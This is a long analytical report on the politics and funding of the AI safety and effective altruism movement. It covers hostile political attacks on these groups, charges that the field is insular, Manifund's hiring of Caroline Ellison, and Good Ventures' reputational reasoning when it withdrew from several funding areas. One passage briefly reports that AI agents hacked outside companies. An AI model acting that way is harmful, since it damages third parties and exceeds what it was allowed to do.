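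It is unclear whether RAND lost any federal work because of Cruz's letter. The letter did not deter Open Philanthropy, which gave RAND another $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2025).

The threat to tax status is more serious, because losing it would affect every donation a charity receives. In September 2026, members of the Senate Finance Committee protested Treasury officials' reported plans to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning organisations before the midterm elections. They named groups including the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, but no AI safety group. That is only mildly reassuring, since a tax review can go on for a long time before outsiders learn of it.

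### Did the scandals cause the attacks?

If FTX and the board crisis destroyed AI safety groups' credibility, critics' attacks would probably rely on the two scandals. If opponents of regulation would have attacked anyway, their attacks would probably follow policy disputes and use whatever material suits the audience. The table compares five attacks whose content is known in some detail.

| Date | Critic and target | Main charge | Use of FTX | Use of the board crisis |
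|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Politico on Open Philanthropy and Horizon | Wealthy donors pay for staff who shape AI law | Identifies EA by its link to Bankman-Fried | None; it had not happened yet |
| September 2024 | Cruz on RAND | RAND helped the Biden administration control speech | None | Mentions McCauley's seat, not the dismissal |
| Autumn 2025 | Washington Examiner on Horizon | Fellows worked on policies that EA favours | None | None |
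| November 2025 | Sacks on EA donors | Billionaires manufactured distrust of AI | Names Bankman-Fried as a donor | None reported |
| September 2026 | Trump adviser's memo on EA and Amodei | EA's values are alien to most Americans | Mentions Bankman-Fried without linking him to the other charges | None reported |

Three of the five examples mention FTX or its founder, and none is known to use Altman's dismissal as an argument. Five examples are too few for a reliable percentage, but the board crisis seems to have affected political debate much less than FTX did.

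The best evidence that the scandals hurt credibility is that people outside the administration still bring up FTX. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) attacked the movement from the left as a justification for oligarchy, and The New Republic filed the article under Bankman-Fried's name, among others. Such critics have no interest in protecting AI companies from regulation. West had also heard that people in policy jobs were nervous about FTX, which could do harm that doesn't appear in any letter or article, for instance if a congressional aide quietly turned down a meeting.

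The timing favours the other explanation. The fiercest attacks came in February 2026, during a contract dispute, and in September 2026, after the calls for slower development. By then FTX had been bankrupt for more than three years. A loss of trust could last that long, since investors stayed unusually sensitive to chemical accidents for about five years after Bhopal, but it wouldn't explain why the attacks intensified in those two months.

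The administration has also targeted many organisations that have nothing to do with FTX. The House Administration Committee Democrats' *Silenced, Sidelined and Under Threat* (2026) lists civil rights groups, universities, media companies and the legal profession among the targets. The report is partisan, but the range of targets makes it likely that AI safety groups would have been targeted even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

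Opponents fit their attacks to the audience, as a congressional race in New York shows. Leading the Future, a $100 million political committee funded by the AI industry, made the state assemblyman Alex Bores its first target. According to *The Influence Machine*, one of its subsidiaries spent more than $4.4 million on advertisements that accused him of helping Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) with deportations, because he had once worked for the software company Palantir. Bores was running in a Democratic primary, where that charge would hurt more than one about AI. The White House memo, which was aimed at conservatives, focused on abortion, veganism and shrimp.

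This evidence suggests that opponents would have attacked AI safety groups even without the scandals, which gave them extra material. Without FTX, Sacks would have had one fewer donor to name, and the memo would have lacked a passing reference. Moskovitz's money, the personal ties to Anthropic and the support for regulation would have remained. The scandals may have done more harm among people with no fixed opinion, such as an aide who turns down a meeting, but there is little evidence about such people either way.

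### Support for AI safety grew anyway

The administration's position has shifted back and forth. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. A little over a year later, a powerful new AI model led officials to reconsider, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. On 2 June 2026, an executive order directed the National Security Agency to set up a system for companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Three months later, officials attacked EA for raising similar fears.

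By then, worry about AI's risks had spread well beyond EA. Curi and Caputo reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had called for slowing AI development after AI agents hacked outside companies. AI safety had become a concern in both parties, and members of Congress had introduced bills on it. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini also reported that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign.

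None of this proves that AI safety groups kept their credibility. The heads of the laboratories were reacting to what AI agents had done, and could support a slowdown without trusting anyone in EA. Even Anthropic has been trying to distance itself from the movement, and Daniela Amodei has said of the EA label, "I don't identify with that terminology". Support for the policies can grow while the label becomes more of a burden, much as the EA members who dropped the name kept working on the same causes.

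Attacks can also backfire. Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far from being the frontrunner when Leading the Future singled him out, and that the attention boosted his campaign. But *The Influence Machine* reports a claim from unnamed policy contacts in Washington that members of Congress are being told to avoid pro-safety positions. If so, the deterrent is probably the prospect of millions of dollars in hostile advertising, which they would face even if EA had never had a scandal.

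## Checking the charge that the field is closed and funds its friends

President Trump's advisers have a political use for the claim that AI safety is a closed network that pays its own members. But philosophers, a socialist magazine and old acquaintances of the rationalist community make similar claims, so a funder can't dismiss all these critics as allies of the AI industry. They object to insularity, meaning reliance on a closed circle for staff, reviewers, ideas and money. Their charge usually combines four claims: money circulates among connected organisations, reviewers and recipients know each other, the field ignores outside ideas, and the community behaves like a cult. Each needs its own evidence, because some may be true and others false.

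### Where the money goes

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that EA now mainly sustains an insular subculture around the tech industry. EA funders claim to choose problems that are important, neglected and tractable. Jacobin argues that AI safety is hardly neglected when Anthropic has gone public at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and that it isn't tractable because nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI. Jacobin concludes that the money instead helps support a self-selecting community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

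Even if the funding is a bad investment, this argument doesn't show that it is corrupt. Anthropic's value reflects what investors will pay for a company that sells AI models, not what anyone spends on making them safe. A funder can also sincerely support research that is unlikely to succeed. A critic needs evidence about who receives the money to show that it goes to friends.

Jacobin's figures come from a public database of EA grants. Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risk, "overwhelmingly in AI safety", and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. The same funder spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. If "overwhelmingly" means even three-quarters, its AI safety spending rose about eightfold in two years. That is possible, but the two totals may also define AI safety differently,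 so the comparison should be checked against the funder's own grant list before anyone relies on it.

Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, told the news agency AFP, in a report that eNCA republished, that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. His account and Jacobin's could both be true, because Jacobin counted one funder in one year and Robinson was describing the whole movement. For his statement to hold in 2025, other donors must have given global health roughly $340 million more than they gave long-term risks. GiveWell's donors may supply that much, but Robinson gave no figures.

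Neither total shows whether the recipients are connected to the funder. A grant to RAND counts as long-term risk funding, just as a grant to a Berkeley meetup does.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2025 is more useful because it names each recipient. Lightcone Infrastructure, the four projects that receive their money through it, and CEA together account for about $2.6 million, just under 8% of the total. The full share going to recipients with ties to the community is higher, but how much higher depends on what counts as a tie. RAND, for example, is connected if its chief executive's ties to Horizon and Anthropic count. If sharing a donor is enough, every recipient on the list is connected. A critic and a defender could therefore disagree completely while both quoting accurate figures from the same list.

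### Reviewers who know the applicants

The field employed only about 400 people in 2022, so anyone qualified to judge an application had a good chance of knowing the applicant. Defenders add that the field was small because few others wanted to join it. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety seven years before ChatGPT, when most foundations showed no interest. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who was initially sceptical of EA's focus on AI, told AFP that without the pioneers nobody would take the issue seriously today.

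A reviewer who has followed an applicant's work for two years can also decide quickly, and may know about failures that the applicant would leave out of a proposal. Without that knowledge, a reviewer has to rely more on credentials, which favours graduates of famous universities and so closes the field in another way.

These replies were stronger in 2022 than they are now. By 2025 the field had almost three times as many staff, and most safety papers at the leading conferences now come from researchers with no link to a known safety organisation or funder. Many of these researchers could review technical proposals, though fewer could judge a policy group or an event venue. Funders therefore no longer have to take all their reviewers from the same few offices.

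People also move between funders and grantees. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to oversee its work on American AI policy. Watney had been co-chief executive of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient Giving had supported from early on, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). The think tank also works on immigration and science funding, so the hire arguably brought in someone whose interests go beyond AI safety. The overlap doesn't show favouritism, but it makes it important to know who will decide on the think tank's next grant.

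Regranting, in which a donor gives budgets to many individuals and lets them choose the grants, is one attempt to make the field less closed. The FTX Future Fund pioneered the method, and MacAskill has recommended it as a way to diversify EA funding. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* set out a plan to distribute about $2 million in six months this way. Regranting lets more people make funding decisions, but regrantors probably find many projects through people they know. If they all know the same people, the grants will still go to overlapping circles of friends.

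### Whether outside ideas get a hearing

The blogger Venkatesh Rao has written alongside the rationalist community for nearly 20 years and has friends deep inside it. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) distinguishes uncertainty within a model from uncertainty about the model. Someone who lowers an estimate from 80% to 60% is expressing uncertainty within a model. Someone uncertain about the model might admit that people from another discipline, culture or moral tradition see something the estimate can't represent. Rao thinks EA and the institutions around it are good at expressing the first kind of uncertainty and bad at the second. In his view, they give modest-looking numbers but mostly don't question their assumptions about what has value and who should set priorities.

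Academic critics had made related objections earlier. Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, wrote that effective altruists mostly act as if they had no serious critics and expect sceptics to be content with small adjustments. The forum essay *Capitalism, power and epistemology* argues that EA's base in elite institutions in rich countries limits which problems and solutions its members can see. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) suggests that the economic interests of billionaires and of academics who need research jobs have captured the movement intellectually. AI safety fits that last theory awkwardly, because some of the groups that EA's donors support want rules that much of the AI industry opposes. Raji's worry about licensing fits the theory better.

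In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) defends effective altruism (EA) with examples of ideas that once seemed far-fetched. Coefficient Giving was the first big funder of the American campaign to build more housing, and EA helped make cash gifts to poor people a standard for judging other aid. Olvera adds that many people now join AI safety because they care about AI, not because of EA, and that the field is becoming a separate movement with its own ways of training newcomers.

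Rao could accept all of this and still make the same objection. A funder that takes up housing policy because it scores well on importance, neglectedness and tractability has accepted a new idea without questioning how it scores ideas. Better evidence against Rao would be a case where an outsider persuaded a funder to change how it scores them. Funders could search their own records for such cases, and one that found none in ten years of records would have reason to worry.

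### What "cult" could mean

Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls EA "a dangerous cult" and means it seriously, though the word is often just an insult, as in the New York Post's "wacky cult", which AFP quoted. Torres says the movement produced Bankman-Fried, whom MacAskill took on as a kind of moral pupil after a lunch in 2012, and fears that Anthropic's public offering will bring it billions more. In the most serious allegations, reported by Alter (2023) in *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better*, seven women connected to EA said they had experienced harassment, coercion and sexual assault within the community.

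A funder can check whether someone who disagreed or left would lose their job, home and friends at once, and whether complaints go to someone independent, even though it can't check whether a group is a cult. The evidence on EA as a whole is mixed. EA has no leader, and MacAskill publicly called the arguments of a prominent book on AI extinction disappointing, according to Olvera. After FTX collapsed, some members dropped EA's name but kept promoting its ideas, which suggests that many people can distance themselves without losing everything, although anyone who had been driven out was unlikely to answer the surveys. Someone whose salary, lease and social life all depend on one circle also has strong reasons not to report abuse by a member of it. The risk varies between projects, so a funder should check the applicant rather than EA in general.

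### Manifund and Caroline Ellison

Manifund is a small charity that runs a website for funding projects, many of them in AI safety. It also handles money and paperwork for other grant programmes, according to *Work at Manifund or Mox* (Carol N, 2026), a recruitment post published on 3 September 2026. Eight days later, Manifund revealed that its colleague "Carol" was Caroline Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of FTX's fraud. Ellison had pleaded guilty and been sentenced to two years in prison. Job seekers who read the post in its first week could not have known that she wrote it.

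In *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026), Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, explained the hire. He had liked Ellison's blog and invited her to Manifest 2026, a festival that Manifund had helped start and which had already caused a separate dispute over its speakers. There she asked about a job. She began a trial on 13 July and joined full-time on 10 August. Chen wrote that she had admitted her faults, helped creditors recover money and served her sentence, and that her financial skills were already useful. For example, she had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions, each worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Chen also felt "a keen debt" to the FTX Future Fund, which had provided seed money for an earlier venture, the prediction market Manifold. He apologised for the pseudonym but defended using it. Ellison said that she was deeply sorry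 and understood why people might not want to work with her.

Many of the objections came from inside the community. Cate Hall commented under the announcement that the decision showed terrible judgement and would probably harm "all sorts of EA orgs" as well as Manifund. Another commenter, Electrace, thought most of Austin Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether Manifund had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Robinson said Ellison had not done the work to earn back trust, and that CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events (Toon, 2026, *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*). Chen called CEA's response "entirely reasonable".

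Manifund was also fighting a clawback suit from FTX's estate. The estate sued Manifold in 2024 for $508,000, added Manifund to the case in July 2025, and now demands at least $1,508,000, according to Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*. Piancey presents the hire as a favour to a friend Chen was indebted to, which goes further than the known facts. By Chen's account, he invited Ellison to the festival because he wanted to meet her, and his debt was to the Future Fund. It is also unclear how employing her would help Manifund in court. But a charity resisting a claim made on behalf of FTX's creditors should expect people to notice when it hires one of the executives who harmed them.

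CEA is the only partner known to have withdrawn. Neither Toon nor Chen names a donor who left, though donors can leave without announcing it. On 12 September Chen wrote that this might be "lights out" for Manifund, and its finances explain why. In a later comment, Chen estimated that it had about $400,000 free to spend, enough for three to six months. Its main income is a 5% fee for matching donors with projects. Collecting the full fee on the roughly $10 million it moves in a year would bring in $500,000, so losing half of those donations would cost it $250,000 a year, more than half its free money. Coefficient Giving had never given Manifund a grant, so it had no support to withdraw. Manifund was still active some weeks later, when Chen invited people to an event on 20 and 21 November at Mox, the San Francisco venue it runs.

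Manifund chose to make the hire, so the bystanders were the other groups Hall had in mind. Chen pointed out that Manifund had two full-time staff in a movement of between 1,000 and 10,000, and had not expected its decision to represent all of EA. Ten weeks after the announcement, Jacobin illustrated an article about the whole movement with a photograph of Ellison and mentioned the hire in the caption. One article is weak evidence of lasting harm, but it shows that even a tiny project can expose other groups to considerable reputational risk.

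The case also partly supports both sides of the argument about insularity. Chen found an employee through a blog he liked and a festival he had helped create, and his announcement mentions no other candidate. Yet people in the same network criticised him publicly within hours, and its central organisation cut a tie within days, which a community that only protected its friends would not have done.

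### Checks a funder can run

The easiest check is for the funder to list the directors and senior staff on both its own side and the grantee's, their recent employers, and any marriages, shared homes or investments that connect them. This shows who has an opportunity to favour whom, and how a scandal at one organisation might reach another. Such a list would have shown that two trustees of the British Effective Ventures charity had roles with FTX's philanthropic arms. In a small field the list will always include some connections, and it can't show that anyone misused them.

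The share of grants that goes to connected groups is informative only when compared with their share of applications. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants have ties to the funder, which accepts 30 of them and 10 of the other 40. Connected groups then receive 75% of the grants from 60% of the applications. Their acceptance rate is 50%, compared with 25% for the rest. Favouritism could explain the gap, but so could stronger applications from people who know what the funder wants.

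Later results can help separate these explanations. If the funder holds friends to a lower standard, connected projects that only just won a grant should do worse than unconnected projects that only just won one. Comparing all the grants would be misleading, because a few outstanding connected projects could hide many poor ones. This test takes years and needs a fair way to score the results, since scorers from the funder's circle may repeat the original bias.

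Grants can go to groups with close ties to EA even when no committee of insiders picks the recipients. Manifund used most of its $500,000 FTX grant for a programme in which successful traders on Manifold chose the charities. The three largest recipients were GiveWell, the Long-Term Future Fund and Rethink Priorities, which together got about $126,000. All three have close ties to EA. This pattern reflects who used the site, and a funder who wanted a different result would have had to attract different users.

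The funder should ask for a register of conflicts of interest and a record of who stepped aside from which decision. Chen's disclosure of a $10,000 personal investment in Pangram, whose software Manifund uses to flag AI-written proposals, is an example of a useful entry. It lets others ask whether Manifund would have chosen the software anyway, though it doesn't answer the question. An empty register may mean that there are no conflicts or that nobody asked about them. Effective Ventures, for example, didn't ask new trustees about conflicts until October 2022. A long register with no record of anyone stepping aside is a worse sign than a short register.

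A funder could test its decisions by sending 20 applications from near its funding bar to paid outside reviewers with no ties to the applicants, with names removed where the work doesn't give them away. If the reviewers rank unconnected applicants much higher than the staff did, someone should find out why. The reviewers may be wrong, since they could lack context that the staff have. Choosing only reviewers who reason like the staff would not address Rao's objection, so a few should come from fields with other methods, such as history or public health.

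Electrace asked Chen where the project advertised, how many applicants had no earlier contact with the community, and how many of those reached an interview or got the job. These questions are a good start for checking recruitment. An advertisement alone proves little, because a manager may already have chosen someone. If newcomers make up 40% of applicants but only 5% of hires over several rounds, either they lack skills the job needs or the project isn't really open to them. Reading a sample of the rejected applications would help tell which.

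For a small grant, say $20,000, a short conflict-of-interest form is probably enough. A funder can run the slower checks once a year across all its grants, which also gives it enough cases to see a pattern.

### When insularity is a fault in itself

Insularity is a fault when it makes decisions worse, even if no journalist notices. Members of a closed circle overlook good applicants they have never met and can repeat each other's mistakes. Before FTX collapsed, someone with doubts about Bankman-Fried could be reassured by the respected people around him who had none, even if they were all relying on each other. The trustees of Our World in Data did their own checks and turned down his fund's money.

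Some grants look like favoritism but are sound. A reviewer who once shared an office with an applicant may still have judged the proposal correctly. Publishing the connection and the reasons for the grant can reduce suspicion in such cases, but it won't improve a poor decision. Outside reviewers and open recruitment can improve decisions, although a hostile critic may give the funder no credit for using them.

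A funder with ties to an applicant can ask whether it would make the grant if the same proposal came from strangers with the same record. If not, it should decline, even if the grant would never draw public criticism. Otherwise, it should weigh the reputational harm from the connection against the project's benefits.

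## How funders weigh reputation, and what that costs

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and AI safety's largest donor, announced that it would leave several areas of work. It had decided that the non-financial burdens of funding some useful projects were too great. Donors rarely explain such choices in public, but Moskovitz defended this one at length in an online discussion, which shows how one donor weighed reputation against results.

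### What Good Ventures left

Good Ventures said it would keep increasing its giving in its existing fields, but would leave a few smaller areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. By default, it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It wanted to focus on strategies that its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to engage with.

It did not list the areas. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), said one was research on whether digital minds, such as future AI systems, might deserve moral consideration, an area his staff had hoped to enter. A commenter named others, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Oliver Habryka reported that Lightcone Infrastructure could apparently no longer get grants through Open Philanthropy either, although it works on AI safety, a field Good Ventures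 continued to fund.

Berger apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and said Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth". The higher bar applied to projects likely to take up the donors' attention, regardless of the projects' budgets. A shortage of money can't explain it, since Good Ventures still planned to give more over time.

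### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz has since deleted his account, and his comments now appear as anonymous, as do some by other people. Many of his are still easy to recognise because he wrote as the donor or others replied to him by name.

He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as costs, and called them "more finite than capital". Every cause he funded took some of his energy, and he found it harder to justify spending it on causes he doubted. His political giving made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in that work. The attacks of 2025 and 2026, several of which named him, suggest that the anxiety was reasonable. By contrast, after long thought he still wasn't convinced that he should fund insect welfare instead of help for chickens, cows or pigs, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about insects to take over. The grants were small, but the number of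 areas like this was growing.

He also felt responsible for what his money did. He couldn't know every grantee, and he had disagreed with the results too often to trust grantees by default. He didn't think he could disown them, "reputationally or otherwise", and he was tired of discovering that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. He first tried narrow cuts, but he couldn't tell when making a grant whether he would later regret it. He then cut whole areas and accepted the loss of some value.

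He had learned from FTX that a second large donor doesn't protect the first. He wrote that outsiders saw him as just another adherent of Bankman-Fried's worldview. He was describing reputational spillover onto a donor, who faced no clawback and had lost no grant.

Moskovitz objected when people summed up his reasons as "PR risk", though his own reply to Habryka had helped cause the confusion. Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna cared especially about work that might hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in ways that might burden them more. Moskovitz answered that this was basically right, but that such work burdened the movement too. Research on digital minds, for example, might make people think that fears about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films. He later withdrew the answer. Unlike most readers, he had taken the second half of Habryka's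 guess to cover more than reputation.

Reputation was clearly one of Moskovitz's reasons, since his Terminator example is about what outsiders would think, but he also gave the insect example, which isn't about that. Another commenter pointed out that most of the past year's hostile coverage had concerned AI risk, FTX and billionaires' philanthropy, and almost none had concerned the areas Good Ventures was leaving. Those were odd areas to cut if Moskovitz wanted only to avoid bad press, and he agreed that plenty of negative attention would continue.

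Some of Moskovitz's objection may have been moral. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, who admitted knowing little of the background, thought he mainly didn't want to support views he considered racist. The commenter added that people often say something will "put others off" to avoid a long argument about whether it is wrong. The motive matters to an applicant because a donor who fears only embarrassment might give anonymously, while one who thinks the project is wrong would refuse even if nobody could find out.

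### Habryka's case against the policy

Habryka isn't a neutral critic, because he runs an organisation that lost a funder through this decision, but Moskovitz accepted part of his description. Habryka argued that Good Ventures had blacklisted particular methods, associations and conclusions within a priority it kept, rather than simply reducing its number of priorities. He asked it to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, even if Moskovitz disliked the community around it. Moskovitz replied that he didn't have time to make such judgements himself and didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's, so he had needed "broad strokes" to get rid of the areas that were causing trouble. They still disagreed about whether the time and trouble saved was worth the good projects excluded.

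Habryka made a second argument in a podcast the following spring. According to Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he said that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be obviously safe as well as actually safe. For example, if one in ten unusual projects would embarrass the donor, staff who can't discuss each one with him may recommend none, even though he might have funded the other nine after a discussion.

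The podcast's hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. In the 2024 discussion, Berger had already conceded that his staff would face more constraints. But he said they had never been free to approve grants alone, and that they were looking for other donors for some of the work Good Ventures was withdrawing from.

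Staff time is also scarce. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even at $300 million, that averages $5 million to $10 million each. Someone with that workload has little time to argue for an awkward $50,000 grant, whether or not the donor would listen.

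Habryka's third argument was that unusual work had brought in other donors. He thought Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb had come to the field partly because of projects like LessWrong and research on neglected questions such as wild animal suffering and decision theory. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive. He had seen the movement become less appealing to other funders and thought a different approach could have attracted a much larger coalition.

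Neither man had a way to settle this. A list of existing donors can't settle it because it includes people who liked the unusual projects and gave money, but leaves out most of the people who were put off by them. An adviser to new donors could test the two theories by asking both those who gave and those who declined which projects had influenced them.

Habryka also warned that a donor who gives in to reputational threats will probably receive more of them. He noted that billionaires buy yachts without having to defend every purchase, and thought they could give money away the same way. Good Ventures' exits from a few areas didn't protect Moskovitz from the attacks of 2026, which focused mostly on politics and Anthropic. But those attacks aren't evidence that the exits encouraged his critics.

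Despite their disagreements, Habryka and Moskovitz both wanted more independent funders. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to help create them through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost. He offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board if that would help it work with other donors.

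### Keeping one's word and managing an image

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning, distinguishes guarding a good name from managing PR, which helps to sort these arguments. She wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she wanted a community that attends to the aspects of reputation it cares about, but doesn't "worry about PR as such". People who guard their good name choose a fixed standard, such as always paying their debts, and try both to meet it and to be known for meeting it. People who manage PR instead try to guess how various audiences, including hostile ones, might react to each thing they do. Salamon thinks this leads to fear and silence, since there is always another possible reaction to worry about.

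The Alignment Research Center followed a standard when it returned its FTX grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers. Moskovitz's refusal to pay for a platform for people he loathes is also closer to a standard than to PR in Salamon's sense, though grantees could not easily follow it without knowing whom he meant. His worry about the Terminator films is PR.

One of her readers objected that honour only works with an audience that judges fairly, while PR deals with antagonists who will distort whatever they find. The White House memo about "shrimp over families" supports the objection, because no record of honest conduct would have prevented it. But PR advice wouldn't have prevented it either, unless the movement had stopped helping shrimp. With a fixed standard, staff and applicants at least know what they may do, and the rules don't change whenever a new critic appears.

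### Conservative policy work and the changes of 2025

Good Ventures was also unwilling to fund some conservative work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes*, after the 2024 election, that it didn't consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and denied that it rejected everything even slightly right of centre. For example, it funded Horizon's fellows, who regularly worked with Republicans.

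Muehlhauser's team sent other right-of-centre proposals to other donors, who had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for them. He said strong proposals were scarce, and that his team had been looking for them for years. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy never met most of the people who could do this work, partly because of its own and Good Ventures' earlier choices. If so, the funding policy partly caused the shortage. This is plausible, because few people start an organisation that they expect the main funder to refuse. But Habryka named no one who had been deterred, and Muehlhauser would have seen the same shortage if few conservatives were interested in AI risk.

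They also disagreed about how much other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team, and pointed to a project with several funders. Other donors were putting $20 million a year into that project, and Habryka credited Open Philanthropy with half of it. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so he reckoned it would take three such projects a year to bring the other donors' share to about 5%. He accepted that Good Ventures' share might be much lower in AI governance. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether a conservative AI policy group could find money.

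Based on the same $600 million, the 2024 exits amounted to less than 5% of annual giving, or less than $30 million a year, spread over several causes. That is a small share for Good Ventures, but $30 million is nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2025 round. If the true figure was near that limit, other donors could not easily have replaced all of it.

On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future, case by case. He didn't think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then working more with other donors. He didn't mention wild animals, invertebrates or Lightcone.

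Berger gave no reason for the change. Research on digital minds may have become more respectable, or Good Ventures may have decided that it had overestimated the risk to its reputation. The wider support for conservative policy groups could also make its grants look less partisan, which would help a donor that the administration's allies were about to attack. Reopening an area may not bring back researchers who took other jobs in 2024.

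### Proposals that never arrive

A funder can't see the projects that people abandon because they expect a refusal. These chilling effects are likely to be larger when applicants don't know where the limits are. Someone who knows that a funder won't support insect welfare can still propose a study of fish, but someone who has only heard that the funder avoids "weird" work may drop both.

Moskovitz chose not to publish the details because he expected people, chiefly effective altruists, to argue over every boundary he described, an attitude he summed up as "give an inch, fight a mile". This probably saved him some arguments, but it left applicants unsure what he would fund. One reader of Muehlhauser's post thought a funder as dominant as Good Ventures owed the field more openness, because people make career decisions based on what it will support. Someone who knew that it would not fund a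 niche might take a well-paid job and donate to that niche instead.

Applicants may also become careful about what they say. Habryka's best guess was that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could reduce a group's chance of a grant, and that criticising Open Philanthropy carried a smaller risk. Muehlhauser shared examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies. These show that criticism of companies was common, but Habryka was concerned about criticism of the donor. Moskovitz accepted, based on Habryka's account, that his decisions were having a chilling effect, and said he would try to reduce it.

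Some of the fear may come from misunderstanding why proposals fail. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmaking staff had held back its spending in that area, and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. An applicant turned down for either reason might blame reputation and warn friends not to apply. A funder can limit such rumours by telling applicants when reputation was not the reason.

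To measure the effect, a funder could pay an outsider to anonymously survey grantees, rejected applicants and people who asked about a grant but never applied. The survey would ask what they had dropped from a proposal or decided not to propose, and why. Staff could then mark which of those projects they would have considered. If they would have considered most of them, the funder is losing projects because people assume it has a rule against them when it doesn't.

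### How other funders handle it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads the decision among many people. An application normally needs a small early payment, called a speculation grant, from someone Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers has chosen. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Tallinn then decides how far to follow each evaluator, so one enthusiastic evaluator he trusts can help a project a lot, even if others find it embarrassing.

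The fund has at least one written limit on its associations: it won't support charities in countries considered adversarial to the United States. In other respects it became more adventurous in 2026, when it opened separate rounds of $2 million to $4 million each for animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement, which includes raising human intelligence. A donor worried about headlines would probably avoid funding human self-enhancement.

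Habryka built the software process behind the fund but thinks it has become too cautious. In a 2026 conversation that Chen published as *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka said the fund had started permanently banning applicants who do anything resembling advocacy of violence, even in a joke told through a fictional character. A firm rule makes sense, because an AI safety group that condoned violence could do great harm to every other group in the field. But a lifetime ban for a joke is much harder to defend, and Habryka feared that people would use the rule to get their opponents excluded.

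He also said the fund had suddenly blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations. About 25 groups had expected the money, and he guessed the block had delayed $3 million to $10 million. He didn't say why, and legal limits on charities' political activity could explain the block as well as reputation could.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, seems to rely on qualitative judgement. Habryka said Longview had to choose grants that looked credible and were easy to explain, which ruled out most of the valuable ones. Chen mostly agreed. Longview is a competitor of sorts to both, since Habryka was planning his own funding platform, with a first round of about $10 million, and Chen runs Manifund. Longview's judgement may soon affect a great deal of money. Chen had the impression that Anthropic employees who could already sell shares planned to give mostly through Longview.

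Habryka predicted that many of these employees would feel burned within a year or two, when they discovered that advisers had hidden projects from them for fear of seeming weird, or had refused a grant because it might anger another funder. An employee can check for this by asking an adviser for a list of the strongest projects it decided not to show them, with a one-sentence reason for each.

Coefficient Giving hopes to direct some of the new AI wealth, so it also has reason to avoid grants that might alarm cautious new donors. Habryka claimed that it now openly favours grants that help it direct future funds and protect its donors' reputations. If he is right, some projects are losing funding because of what donors it has not yet recruited might think.

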